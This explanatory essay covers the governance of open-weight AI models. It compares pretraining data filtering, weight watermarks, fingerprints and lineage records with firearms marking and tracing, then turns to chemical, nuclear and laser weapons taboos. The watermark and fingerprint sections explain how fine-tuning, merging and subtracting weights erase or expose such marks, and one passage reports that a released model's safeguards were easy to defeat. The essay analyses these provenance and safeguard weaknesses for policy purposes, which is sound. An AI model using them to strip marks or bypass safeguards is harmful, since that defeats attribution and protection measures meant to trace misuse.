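A model's knowledge is usually spread across billions of weights, so dangerous information is hard to remove the way an editor would cut a paragraph from a paper. The nearest equivalent to redaction is to filter the dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did something similar with hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for its open-weight model, although AI companies disclose little about how they filter or how well it works.

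*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of biology filtering for open-weight language models. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text that touched on dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. On questions about that biology that didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

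*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, found a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data, and its score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The two studies used different tests, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting that spared the model's other skills.

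Filtering training data seems to work better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tested removing individual words and phrases as well as whole documents. Removing words and phrases left the largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For removing whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

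Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, saw the same trend in models that learn the patterns of proteins instead of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data hurt larger models more on tasks involving viruses, but barely affected them on other proteins. Some families of viruses accounted for much more of the effect than others. Later training may restore some of what a filter removes.

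All of these models were small. The trend is encouraging, but nobody has shown publicly that it continues up to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more than 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Filtering also has the same weakness as redacting the H5N1 papers, because the missing information may be available elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A model that can search the web could do the same with any paper still online, so the filter would mostly protect against users who do not know what to look for.

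Choosing which data to remove is also difficult. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance the few biological data points that enable only harmful predictions, so developers have to exclude large amounts of data, including some that would help with vaccines and treatments. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), says developers have to guess which data matters because they have no expert guidance. Pannu would give legitimate researchers access to the riskiest data but stop people from posting it where anyone can download it anonymously. This restriction would need exceptions for outbreaks, when scientists most need to share data quickly.

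A newer method is meant to combine redaction with a trusted channel. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes training a model so that its knowledge of a subject such as virology collects in a separate module that the developer can delete. In tests on models of up to five billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and let vetted laboratories use the complete model on the developer's own servers. Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models. A developer that used it would have to guard the complete model better than Meta guarded LLaMA.

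## Marking and tracing weapons that cannot be recalled

Governments cannot recall the world's guns, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA. Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* puts the total at about a billion in 2017, the latest year it covers. Civilians held 857 million of them, up from 650 million in 2006. In 2026, 52 states reported having collected about 464,000 weapons, less than 0.05% of the 2017 total.

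Marks and records have the more modest purpose of helping people find where guns leave the legal market. *Towards BMS7* (2021), a briefing from IANSA, a network of groups that campaign against gun violence, points out that most illegal guns were once legal. A dealer, soldier, thief or government moved them out of the legal market, which specialists call diversion. Tracing means following a gun from its maker through its holders to find where it was diverted, so that someone can stop more guns from leaving the same way.

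### How a trace works

1. The manufacturer stamps each gun with its name, the country and a serial number. The main mark goes on the frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, because owners can easily replace other parts.
2. The importing country adds its own mark, ideally with the year, so that investigators can start there instead of at the factory.
3. Manufacturers, dealers and governments record who received each gun.
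4. Police who recover an illegal gun send its marks and a description to the country that made or last imported it.
5. That country looks up the gun and replies with the next recipient. Investigators repeat the request until they reach the last legal holder.

In early 2016, for example, Iraqi forces recovered a guided anti-tank missile from Islamic State in Iraq. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, used the missile's marks to identify the Bulgarian factory that had made it, then asked Bulgaria where it had gone. Bulgaria replied that it had exported the missile to the US Army through an American dealer in December 2015. The buyer had promised not to pass it on without permission.

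The investigators concluded that the weapon had then gone to a group fighting in Syria, and from there to Islamic State, within two months of leaving the factory. The marks and sales papers showed that it was diverted after the American purchase, but not who had handed it to Islamic State. Bulgaria still had a reason to examine similar orders more closely.

### Two agreements

Two international agreements set the rules for marking and tracing weapons. The UN Firearms Protocol is a treaty with more than 120 members, though the United States and Russia have not joined. The International Tracing Instrument covers every UN member but, as Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006) explains, is a political rather than a legal agreement.

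| | Firearms Protocol (2001) | International Tracing Instrument (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| **Force** | Legally binding on its members | A political promise by all UN members |
| **Mark at manufacture** | Required | Promised |
| **Mark at import** | Required | Promised "to the extent possible" |
| **Records** | At least 10 years | At least 30 years for manufacture, 20 for other records |
| **Other duties** | License imports and exports; make trafficking and tampering with marks a crime | Answer trace requests, with exceptions for secrecy and national security |
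| **Main gap** | Transfers between governments | Ammunition |

Neither agreement bans the legal trade in guns, and neither has inspectors. The protocol's ten-year minimum for keeping records is short for guns that can work for half a century. A country could meet it and still have no record of a rifle it imported in the 1990s.

### What tracing has achieved

According to a United Nations briefing in June 2026, trace requests sent by reporting states rose by 400% between 2022 and 2025. The share of requests that found a match rose from 42% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, but was as low as 6% in some categories. Sixty-nine states said they had procedures for tracing.

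These figures come only from states that submitted reports. The number reporting fell from 120 in 2018 to 83 in 2026, and only 22 of those 83 gave any data on tracing. Countries with poor records are probably less likely to report, so the worldwide match rate may well be below 47%. A match also does not always identify the point of diversion, because the trail may stop at a dealer who closed years ago.

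Field investigators can sometimes do better, because they examine weapons where people are using them. Conflict Armament Research has recorded more than a million weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of a global reporting mechanism* (2026). Its teams have worked in more than 40 countries affected by conflict and documented thousands of diversions, and their evidence has supported prosecutions and sanctions. The Council was making the case for more funding, so it had reason to stress the successes. But it acknowledges that governments decide for themselves whether to answer the investigators' requests. Without a reply, the investigators will not say whether a transfer was legal.

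### Erased marks and guns that never had any

Nine in ten of the states that answered a UN survey had seized guns with erased marks. Most offenders used simple tools such as grinders and drills. Laboratories can sometimes recover an erased number because stamping changes the metal underneath, but deep grinding removes that metal too.

Record-keeping is often weaker than marking. *Challenges and Opportunities in Firearms Marking and Record-Keeping* (2026), a presentation by the firearms consultancy Arquebus, describes paper files, bad data and registries that miss part of a gun's history. New designs add to the difficulty because some guns are largely polymer, which holds a mark less well than steel, and owners of modular guns can swap major parts. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, has called for tamper-resistant marks and real-time digital records for all new weapons, but 45% of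 reporting states are not ready even to consider new marking technology.

Some guns never had a serial number. American companies used to sell kits of nearly finished parts, which people could buy without a background check and assemble at home. US police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the federal government required sellers of many kits to put serial numbers on them, keep records and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025.

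The court decided only that the 1968 gun control law covers at least some kits, so makers of less complete kits can still argue that the law doesn't cover theirs. The rule applies to companies that sell to many people, and it does not require hobbyists to mark guns they build for themselves, for instance from the 3D-printing files that export law restricts.

### Watermarks in a model's weights

AI developers have three rough equivalents to a gun's marks and records: watermarks, fingerprints and lineage records.

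A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text a model writes. At each step, a language model chooses among several plausible next tokens. A secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, and the watermark makes the model choose favoured ones slightly more often. A detector can identify this pattern, though readers do not notice it. The usual method adds the watermark in the software that runs the model, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch it off.

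Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, build the preference into the last layer of the weights instead. The developer then tests a text of T tokens by comparing how likely each token is under the marked and the original model:

score = (1/T) × Σ log(probability under marked model ÷ probability under original model)

A high score suggests that the marked model wrote the text. In tests on two models with seven billion weights each, the detector caught nearly every 200-token passage while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human ones. Compressing the weights did not weaken detection. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, the detector still caught every news-style passage from one of the models, but only about 70% of its answers to instructions, which are closer to what people use models for.

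Other watermarks have been less durable. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that even a few steps of fine-tuning could remove the ones it tested. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked model on German or mathematics. The detection rate for text in the new language or subject fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%.

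Merging models by blending their weights also weakens a watermark. When Scharff and colleagues blended a marked model equally with its unmarked original, detection of one watermark fell from about 89% to 34%. They then developed a training method that simulates merging. It raised detection of another watermark by an average of 25 percentage points after one common type of merge. Hobbyists and companies often merge models for innocent reasons, so many watermarks would disappear without anyone trying to remove them.

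OpenStamp cannot protect a model that is already public. The developer has to keep the original weights secret, because anyone with both the original and watermarked weights could subtract one from the other and find the mark. It is therefore too late for Moonshot to use OpenStamp on Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the company could watermark its next model.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint identifies the model itself instead of the text it produces. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes methods that examine a model's weights from methods that only ask it questions. Some developers plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question, while others look for traits the model already has.

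In 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Developers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest suspected that it was a copy of their own model, which could read characters on ancient bamboo strips because they had trained it on unpublished scans. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made the same mistakes. This accidental fingerprint settled the dispute, and the students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

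In tests, planted fingerprints vary widely in how well they survive changes to the model. In *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning completely erased one older fingerprint, and the paper's own method survived merging almost perfectly. *ForgetMark* (2026) describes a fingerprint that resists merging but fades as users continue to fine-tune the model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that nearly all the marked models with three or seven billion weights kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning, while a few smaller ones lost theirs.

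Tests of instructional fingerprinting have produced conflicting results. In *KinGuard*, merging quickly erased the fingerprints, whereas in *DNF* (2026) they survived merging well and fine-tuning completely. The papers used different models and settings, which may explain the difference. Most of this research also comes from people testing their own methods on small models, so a developer should not assume that a fingerprint will last in a model with trillions of weights.

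Distillation is harder to trace because the new model learns only from another model's outputs and inherits no weights. But a watermark can survive it. One standard way to watermark a model is to train it on marked text, so a rival's model trained on enough marked answers might pick up the pattern by accident. That could provide evidence in disputes like the one over whether Moonshot distilled American models.

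| Evidence of origin | After fine-tuning | After merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | Often much weaker | Weaker, unless trained to resist merging | May carry over if the new model learns from enough marked text |
| Planted fingerprint | Anywhere from intact to gone | Anywhere from intact to gone | Probably lost, since copied answers rarely include the secret ones |
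| Direct comparison of weights | Usually still clear | Partly clear | No help |
| Public lineage record | Depends on the uploader | Depends on the uploader | Often missing |

### Records of which model came from which

On Hugging Face, a person who uploads a modified model can add a tag naming the model it came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. They found that one IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over up to five generations, and that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms.

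The tags are voluntary, nobody systematically checks them, and someone who adapts a model for crime has good reason to leave them out. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated standard records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. A third of the models had no model card, the page that describes what a model is and how to use it. The records scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, including 20 points for basic fields that every record had. The part covering training data, limitations and safety was about 20% complete.

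### One mark on countless copies

A serial number can help trace a gun to its holder because each gun has its own number and one holder at a time. But everyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets identical files, so a watermark or fingerprint is more like a maker's stamp without a serial number. It can show that a text or a model came from Moonshot's release, but not who used it.

A developer could in theory give each recipient a differently marked copy of a model. This might work for a model shared with a few dozen laboratories, as Meta first intended with LLaMA, because the mark on a leaked copy would show which laboratory it came from. It would work badly for a public download, because once someone reposts a copy, its mark no longer identifies the user. People with different copies could also merge them to blur the marks.

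Many harmful uses also leave investigators with nothing to test. Someone who runs a model on a home computer and asks it about a pathogen does not have to publish the answers. A cyberattack may leave code behind, but code, like mathematics, is harder to watermark because it gives a model less freedom in choosing tokens.

False alarms are another problem when investigators search widely. Suppose they check 100,000 online posts, of which a marked model wrote 1,000. A detector that catches 99% of the model's posts finds 990. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000, that adds another 990, so the model wrote only half of the flagged posts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the wrongly flagged posts to 99. But Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a formal statistical test, and a defence lawyer would probably challenge it on that basis. Attackers may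 also be able to forge some watermarks to make another model appear responsible.

### What marks could still do

Marks are more useful when police already have a suspect's computer. They can calculate a model file's hash, a short code derived from its contents, and compare it with the hashes of public models. An exact match identifies the release. If the suspect has changed the weights, police can compare them with those of the models they were probably derived from. They may find that the model came from a modified version on Hugging Face, and ask the company which account uploaded that version. This would still not show what the suspect did with the model.

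Hosting platforms could make such a trace much easier. A platform could require uploaders to name the parent model, and because it often stores both sets of weights, it could check many of these claims itself. If a modified model turned out to be built for crime, the platform could find and review the models derived from it. Like the American rule on gun kits, this requirement would put the duty on a business that serves many people rather than on each user.

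Traces could show what went wrong with a developer's release. If investigators repeatedly found that attackers had started from the same model, regulators could ask whether its developer had tested how easily users could remove the safeguards, and require better tests before the next release. Regulators would need to know how widely people use each model, since the most popular one will turn up in many incidents even if it is no more dangerous than the rest. Download counts are a poor measure of use because one downloaded copy can serve one person or a million.

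## Weapons taboos when the means of harm are easy to get

A taboo limits what people are willing to do, so it doesn't depend on marks in a model's weights or on inspectors. A mark cannot show who used a copy of the model, and no government can watch everyone who has a copy.

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) defines a norm as a shared expectation about behaviour, a standard of right or wrong. A taboo is an especially forceful norm, which people follow without stopping to calculate. Because a taboo is a belief rather than a behaviour, the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 does not by itself prove that one exists. States may hold back for other reasons.

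| Reason for holding back | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|
| Legal ban | Leaving the treaty, or finding a gap in it |
| Deterrence | An enemy that cannot retaliate |
| Little military use | A better version of the weapon, or a target that suits it |
| Taboo | A change in what people find acceptable |

Several of these reasons usually apply at once. A weapon can also be taboo without being clearly illegal. The nuclear powers have never accepted a general ban on using nuclear weapons, and in 1996 the World Court could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

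### How gas and nuclear weapons became taboo

The political scientist Richard Price traces the taboo on chemical weapons partly to accident. Price and Tannenwald (1996) write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates at The Hague in 1899 agreed not to use gas shells, which nobody had yet developed, because they thought the promise hardly mattered. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the army departments responsible for gas exaggerated its dangers to win tariffs and funding, which frightened the public into wanting a ban.

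At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state pushed through a ban on poison gas against the unanimous advice of a committee of experts. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but the ban became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using chemical weapons in war. Delegates accepted each new ban partly because it seemed only to repeat the previous one.

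As evidence that the taboo grew stronger, Price points out that people stopped defending gas in public. During the First World War, German officials argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart. In the 1920s, an American senator called it kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. In the 1980s, Iraq did not admit to using gas against Iran until the last year of their war, and it still claimed to support the general rule against it. But Iraq had used gas for years, so the taboo affected its leaders' public statements far more than their use of gas.

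*Poison Weapons Taboo* (Cole, 1998) describes Michael Mandelbaum's suggestion that the taboo comes from an evolved human aversion to poison, but Price rejects this. An inborn aversion would not explain why Italy thought it could justify gassing Ethiopians in 1935–36 by saying that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation.

In 1945 most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a bigger version of the bombs already burning Japanese cities, and 80% of Americans surveyed after the war approved of its use. Tannenwald finds the first signs of a nuclear taboo only later, in the Korean War. When President Truman let slip in November 1950 that atomic weapons were "under active consideration", the British prime minister hurried to Washington. A State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster" and would react far more strongly to it than to ordinary bombs that did the same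 damage.

Tannenwald calls this kind of evidence "taboo talk". If leaders weighed only costs and benefits, the records should contain only that kind of reasoning. They also contain many military reasons for not using the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the United States had too few bombs to spare any from the defence of Europe, that Korea offered few good targets, and that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. So the records show that moral feeling and foreign opinion entered the discussion, but not that they settled it. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo is necessary to explain the whole pattern of non-use, which includes Vietnam and the 1991 war against Iraq, where the enemy had no nuclear weapons.

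Self-interest can also explain much of that pattern, even if leaders have no moral objection to using nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin (2025) note in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that a state may refrain from using nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear enemy because it fears setting a precedent that others will follow.

### Gas in the Second World War

The Second World War is the best test of the rival explanations, because both sides had large stocks of gas and abandoned most other restraints. According to Price and Tannenwald, historians generally give three reasons why the armies did not gas each other: fear of retaliation, public and official abhorrence backed by the Geneva Protocol, and a lack of preparation for chemical warfare. They argue that the taboo underlies all three. Armies were unprepared partly because they regarded gas as illegitimate, and without the taboo it is not obvious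 why leaders feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs.

The choice of victims suggests that deterrence limited the use of gas. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, which could not reply in kind, but hardly ever against American or British troops. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gassing Germany and told them to ignore the moral question. They advised against it, mainly because Germany would retaliate and gas would not win the war. The German government, meanwhile, was murdering people with gas in extermination camps on an enormous scale, so a horror of poison was not what kept it from using gas in battle.

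The Pacific war offers the best evidence for the taboo against gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and that the United States had no retaliation to fear. The second claim is too strong, since Japan had gas of its own, and until May 1945 Germany might have treated an American attack as permission to use gas too. Fear of retaliation was much weaker after Germany surrendered. Some American officers proposed using gas, but the United States did not, even though it kept burning Japanese cities and dropped two atomic bombs. Deterrence explains well why armies in Europe did not use gas, but the taboo, or the lack of preparation it had caused, better explains American restraint in the last months of the Pacific war.

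### What people say they would accept

Since 2013, researchers have tested the nuclear taboo with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read slightly different stories. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about destroying an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when nuclear and conventional missiles were equally likely to succeed. That share rose to about half when the conventional strike was only half as likely to work as the nuclear one. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent.

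Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the 1945 choice between invading Japan and dropping the atomic bomb. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a story in which Iran attacks an American warship and the United States declares war. The president can march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. The table uses figures from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

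| Alternative to the ground war | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians | 47.7% |

About 59% of Americans surveyed said they would support a president who had ordered the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. Sagan called this the study's most shocking finding, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) found the same reasoning in Britain, France and Israel, with Israelis the most willing to support such strikes and the British the least.

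Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied that the story had forced people to choose between two horrors. When they repeated the experiment with an open question, most people rejected both options in favour of negotiation, withdrawal or strikes on military targets. More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst, and people first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve the strike. The questions could also weaken the norm, since people who had just read the bombing story were more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal.

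The largest recent version, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), supports parts of both positions. Its fourteen surveys of 2,957 Americans varied the number of soldiers at risk. Support for a strike killing 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when the story gave no figure for American deaths to 50% when the figure was 40,000. Support for a strike killing 2 million never rose much above a third. That is well below the 47.7% in 2015, but the samples and stories differ too much for a firm comparison. About 70% of all choices were to continue the ground war.

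When the researchers then offered both strikes together, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40% among people who had first seen only the 2-million strike, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. If the prohibition were absolute, adding an option should not have weakened it so easily.

Leaders decide whether to order nuclear strikes, however, and they may be more cautious than the public. Goddard and Larkin cite research on Cold War war games in which officials worried about being seen as warmongers. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the public would not stop a president, but weaker evidence of what the president would do. They also suggest that people sincerely hold a rule in the abstract but drop it when breaking it seems to save their own side.

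### Syria, Ukraine and the landmine treaty

In October 2013, soon after the sarin attack near Damascus, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons. Governments condemned it, both sides denied responsibility, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chlorine attacks that followed make this argument look too hopeful. Denial shows that a government expects consequences if it is caught, but if it can easily deny responsibility, it may go on using the weapon in smaller amounts.

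In a similar case in Ukraine, the United States accused Russia in May 2024 of using tear gas, which the Convention forbids as a method of warfare, and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers also use to fumigate soil. The OPCW later confirmed tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches, but it had not been asked to say who was responsible. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russia's use of these chemicals had become widespread. Ukraine had by then alleged about 9,000 attacks, and the Dutch government linked at least three deaths directly to them. Russia denies the allegations and accuses Ukraine of the same thing.

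Russian soldiers reportedly drop the gas from drones to drive Ukrainian troops out of shelters, so that ordinary weapons can kill them. The gas is useful and cheap, and Ukraine could not respond in kind without endangering its foreign support. The taboo against chemical weapons has probably helped to keep nerve agents off the battlefield, though Russia would also have to consider how other countries might respond. The taboo has not prevented the use of less lethal chemicals, because a state can present each grenade as too minor to matter.

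Several countries have openly left the 1997 landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which does not let a member's withdrawal take effect while it is at war. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. These governments decided that they might need mines, though none argued that mines had become humane.

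Trabucco concludes in a Hoover Institution essay that bans usually collapse once a technology becomes central to military power. The five withdrawals from the mine ban treaty fit that pattern, but more than 160 countries remain in it. No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, not even those accused of breaking it. Russia denies using gas rather than defending its use, which suggests that the chemical taboo is considerably stronger than the one on mines.

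### Blinding lasers

States sometimes ban a weapon before it has spread. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States had working prototypes and a Chinese company had begun offering a portable model for sale, but no army had used the weapon widely. The Red Cross and other campaigners had warned of young veterans blinded for life. The protocol has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have blinded soldiers systematically since.

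The rival explanation also fits this case, because armies gave up a weapon they hardly needed. The ban left them free to use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and disable sensors, and it does not cover blindness that those uses cause by accident. Even so, the timing helped, because no army had to scrap an arsenal or retrain its troops, and no manufacturer had many customers to lose.

Lasers became cheap and common. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration recorded more than 12,000 reports of people pointing them at aircraft. Most of these people were probably careless rather than trying to kill anyone, but a norm among armies did not restrain them.

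### Whom a taboo binds

A taboo restrains people who have absorbed it and people who fear how others will respond if they break it. Armies have officers who can refuse orders, allies who can withdraw help, and reputations that last for decades. Professions can expel members. These pressures are why soldiers still mostly observe the 1899 Hague ban on expanding bullets, even though hunters and police forces legally buy such bullets in large numbers.

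Small groups are harder to restrain with a taboo, though some depend on supporters who would be disgusted by mass murder. In 1975 the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued that terrorists mostly wanted an audience rather than a high death toll, and many groups since then have behaved that way. But Aum Shinrikyo, which expected the apocalypse, did not, and Islamic State used mustard gas in Syria and Iraq.

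Numbers make this worse. If each of n holders of a weapon has an independent chance p of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a strong taboo keeps p, each holder's yearly chance of misusing a weapon, down to one in 10,000. With nine holders, the number of nuclear states, the chance of any misuse in a year is about 0.09%. With 100,000 holders, misuse is almost certain, and the expected number of attacks is ten a year. The taboo is still worth having, since there might be a thousand attacks without it. But it can only reduce the number of attacks, and even one may be too many if the weapon could start an epidemic.

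A norm can weaken even among groups that depend on their reputations, such as ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. Victims pay only if they trust the gang to restore their files. In March 2020 several gangs promised to spare hospitals during the pandemic. In December 2022 the LockBit gang apologised for an attack on a children's hospital in Toronto, blamed a partner and gave the hospital a free key to unlock its files. But after police disrupted another gang, ALPHV, in December 2023, its administrator encouraged partners to attack hospitals, and many of its later victims were in health care.

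### Which uses of AI people already condemn

A taboo against a harm can extend to using AI to cause it. Using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon is already indefensible because the weapons themselves are. Hacking carries no comparable taboo. Sukin asked Americans to compare military strikes that varied in their weapon, their effectiveness and the number of civilians they would kill. With the other features held constant, people favoured cyberattacks most, followed by conventional strikes, with chemical and biological strikes far behind. States also routinely spy on one another's networks. A general taboo on AI hacking is therefore unlikely, though a narrower one on attacking hospitals or water supplies would have some existing basis.

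The sexual abuse of children is a hard test of whether norms among users can prevent misuse, since almost no conduct is more widely condemned. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 criminal. Offenders used openly available image models on their own computers. Condemnation surely deters many people, but it did not stop those who already wanted the images and could make them in private.

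Governments have said most about weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, Voice of America reported that month. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), said only that AI should stay "always under human control".

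This promise restrains the two countries very little. Nobody has defined "involved", which could mean choosing each target or approving an operation that then runs by itself, and nobody can check whether the promise is kept. Both countries also have strong military reasons to automate. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded their use of drones while diplomats discussed limits. But the gas declaration of 1899 also seemed trivial to the people who signed it. A vague promise can give later negotiators something to reaffirm, and like the unverified ban on biological weapons, it gives other governments grounds for complaint. It would not restrain a private person with an open-weight model.

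Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used a model, let alone which one, which makes it hard to condemn the misuse. A norm against using a model in a particular way would therefore depend mostly on users' consciences. A norm against the harm itself is easier to maintain, because people can condemn a deliberate epidemic or a hospital attack without knowing how the attacker planned it.

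### Norms for the people who release models

Publishing a model is much easier to attribute than using one. The developer puts its name on the release, and anyone can test the files. The developer also has employees, customers and investors who may object, and the site hosting the files has a reputation to protect. This is the main argument for focusing on norms among developers and hosts, who are few and visible, rather than among users, who are many and hard to identify.

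Norms against sharing harmful AI models have worked at least once, though late. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from an extremist section of 4chan, let it post there thousands of times and put the weights on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. About 360 researchers and others signed a letter condemning the release. A host's rule has limited effect unless the other large hosts adopt it. In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. 404 Media then found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

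At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers, including Meta and Zhipu, also promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own limits, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. Zhipu later published GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic's testers found easy to defeat. Publishing the model may not have broken the promise, which is one weakness of the agreement.

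Developers also have a competing norm that good researchers share their work. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, many researchers accused it of hype and secrecy. OpenAI published the model that November. Goddard and Larkin criticise most research on nuclear norms for treating a norm as a fixed barrier, when people constantly argue over which norm applies. That argument is far from settled for open-weight models, and both sides appeal to the public good. A norm against publishing any powerful model would probably fail. A narrower norm against publishing models that have given novices serious help with biological weapons in tests would restrict developers much less and would draw on an existing taboo.

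A taboo would still have to hold almost everywhere. If thirty developers each had a 1% chance of publishing such a model in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 26%. Cutting each developer's chance to 0.1% would lower that to about 3%. Campaigners, customers and governments can realistically put that kind of pressure on thirty organisations. However, most of those that publish the leading open models are in China, where foreign critics have little influence and the government's view matters more than a public letter.
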